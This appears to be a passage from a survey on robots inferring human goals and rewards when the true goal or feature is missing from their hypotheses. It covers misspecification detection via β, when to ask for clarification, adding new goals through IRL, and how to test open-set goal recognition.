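Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect missing features. Suppose the robot knows two features, and three available actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The middle action is never strictly the best, whatever the weights are, so a person who orders it has either made a mistake or cares about something other than the two features. They prove that a robot using the maximum-likelihood reward, with a generous limit on the size of the weights, follows the first order whenever some weights would make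 the ordered action the best. A robot with a complete set of features should therefore nearly always obey the first order, and disobeying it is a sign that features may be missing.

Milli and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Bobu and colleagues' warning, but the data differ. Milli and colleagues' simulations draw the features of every action at random at each step, so an irrelevant feature soon stops matching the person's choices. Someone who demonstrates the same task a few times in the same kitchen gives the robot much less variety. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes how expressive reward models then overfit the few demonstrations, and how several different objectives explain the same behavior.

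The grid shows both effects. Adding Y to the list corrects the error, since the second walk then gives Y a posterior of 0.80 and C a posterior of 0.19. But if every cell is a candidate, (2,4) and all the cells north of it fit the walk exactly as well as Y does.

In the extreme case of an unrestricted reward function, for every policy a Boltzmann actor could follow there is some reward that fits, so a test for poor fit would never find a problem, however far the inferred reward was from what the person wanted. A richer class of rewards helps if it contains the missing feature and the demonstrations vary enough to identify that feature. Otherwise it hides a gap that the test could have detected.

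### What to do when nothing fits

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every hypothesis. A robot doing its own task near a person could instead ignore a push it can't explain. This is reasonable if the push was an accident, but if the person wanted the cup upright, the robot will keep carrying it at the wrong angle.

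The decision to ask must depend on how well the listed goals explain the observed actions. BALI, the kitchen robot system, instead asks when the entropy over its goals is high. In the walk to X, the entropy over A, B and C is 81% of its maximum after the first step and 47% when the actor arrives. A robot with this rule would become less likely to ask as the evidence against all three goals grew.

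Two papers study what to ask about the features of a reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β to represent how much attention the person paid to it. If a person carries a cup past a laptop at very different distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may not have been paying attention to it. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it asks. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies how to resolve features that a robot has already flagged as unclear, but it assumes that a set of candidate features is available. A question about the laptop won't reveal a concern about the person's body unless the person brings it up.

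Waiting can expose a masked goal. If standing still is a fifth possible action on the grid and the actor stops at Y, "none" becomes more probable than C after nine time steps. By then the actor has already reached Y, so the inference comes too late for a robot that was supposed to help it get there.

A robot can also act more cautiously while it waits. Fisac and colleagues' robot keeps a joint belief over β and a list of likely destinations. When β is low, the person's predicted positions spread out in all directions, so the robot leaves more room. Older observations gradually count for less, so β can recover once the person's movements fit one of the destinations again.

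A simulated quadcopter was tested on recordings of 48 walks by 16 people. In one setup, people walked to two destinations on the quadcopter's list and then back to the start, which wasn't on it. The quadcopter kept a similar minimum distance from them whether it estimated β or used a fixed value of 0.05 or 10, but it reached its own destination several seconds faster when it estimated β. In another setup, people walked around a coffee spill that the quadcopter didn't know about. Its flights were then both safer and faster with the estimated β than with either fixed value. Because the walks were recorded, the test couldn't measure how people would have reacted to the quadcopter.

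### Adding the missing goal

Bendale and Boult define *open-world recognition* as a cycle in which the system labels an input as unknown, a person says what it is, and the system adds the new class without retraining from scratch. Zurek and colleagues do something similar for goals. When β̂ is low for every known goal, the robot asks for a few demonstrations, uses maximum-entropy IRL to learn a cost function, and adds it to the list. In their tests, β̂ for the new goal then rose as the person moved, and the robot began to help. The two methods combine well because goal recognition handles the familiar tasks and IRL is needed only when no known goal fits.

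The new reward can still lack a feature. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* addresses this by comparing a demonstration with a worse trajectory and using language to explain the difference. If the explanation includes a feature missing from the reward, the system adds it and learns the reward again.

All these methods start by detecting behavior that doesn't fit any of the hypotheses. When the goal is masked, the robot has no reason to ask for demonstrations and may keep helping with C whenever the person wants to go to Y. A correction from the person could reveal the mistake, unless the robot dismisses it as noise.

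### Few recent tests leave out the true goal

Most recent goal recognition papers, including *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, keep a closed set of candidate goals. *GRAIL* calls this a limitation and leaves open-set recognition to future work. It says open-set recognition would need tools such as novelty detection, goal discovery or generating new hypotheses during recognition.

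Fu and colleagues come closer to an open-set test. Their system didn't know any of the tasks in its user study in advance. It had a library of relevant skills for some tasks, and for the others it had to build and correct skills over repeated interactions. Its assistance on those other tasks improved with repetition. CASPER, a competing system, couldn't add skills for new goals and spent longer on these tasks because it still tried to infer what the person wanted. The study measured how often each system inferred the right goal and how long it spent helping, but these figures don't show how often a system noticed that the right goal was missing.

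A test of that ability would need to include problems where "none of these" is the right answer, count false alarms on problems where the goal is listed, and report results for detectable and masked goals separately. A recognizer that detects every walk to X and no walk to Y would score 50% on an even mix of the two, but close to 100% on a test with only goals like X.
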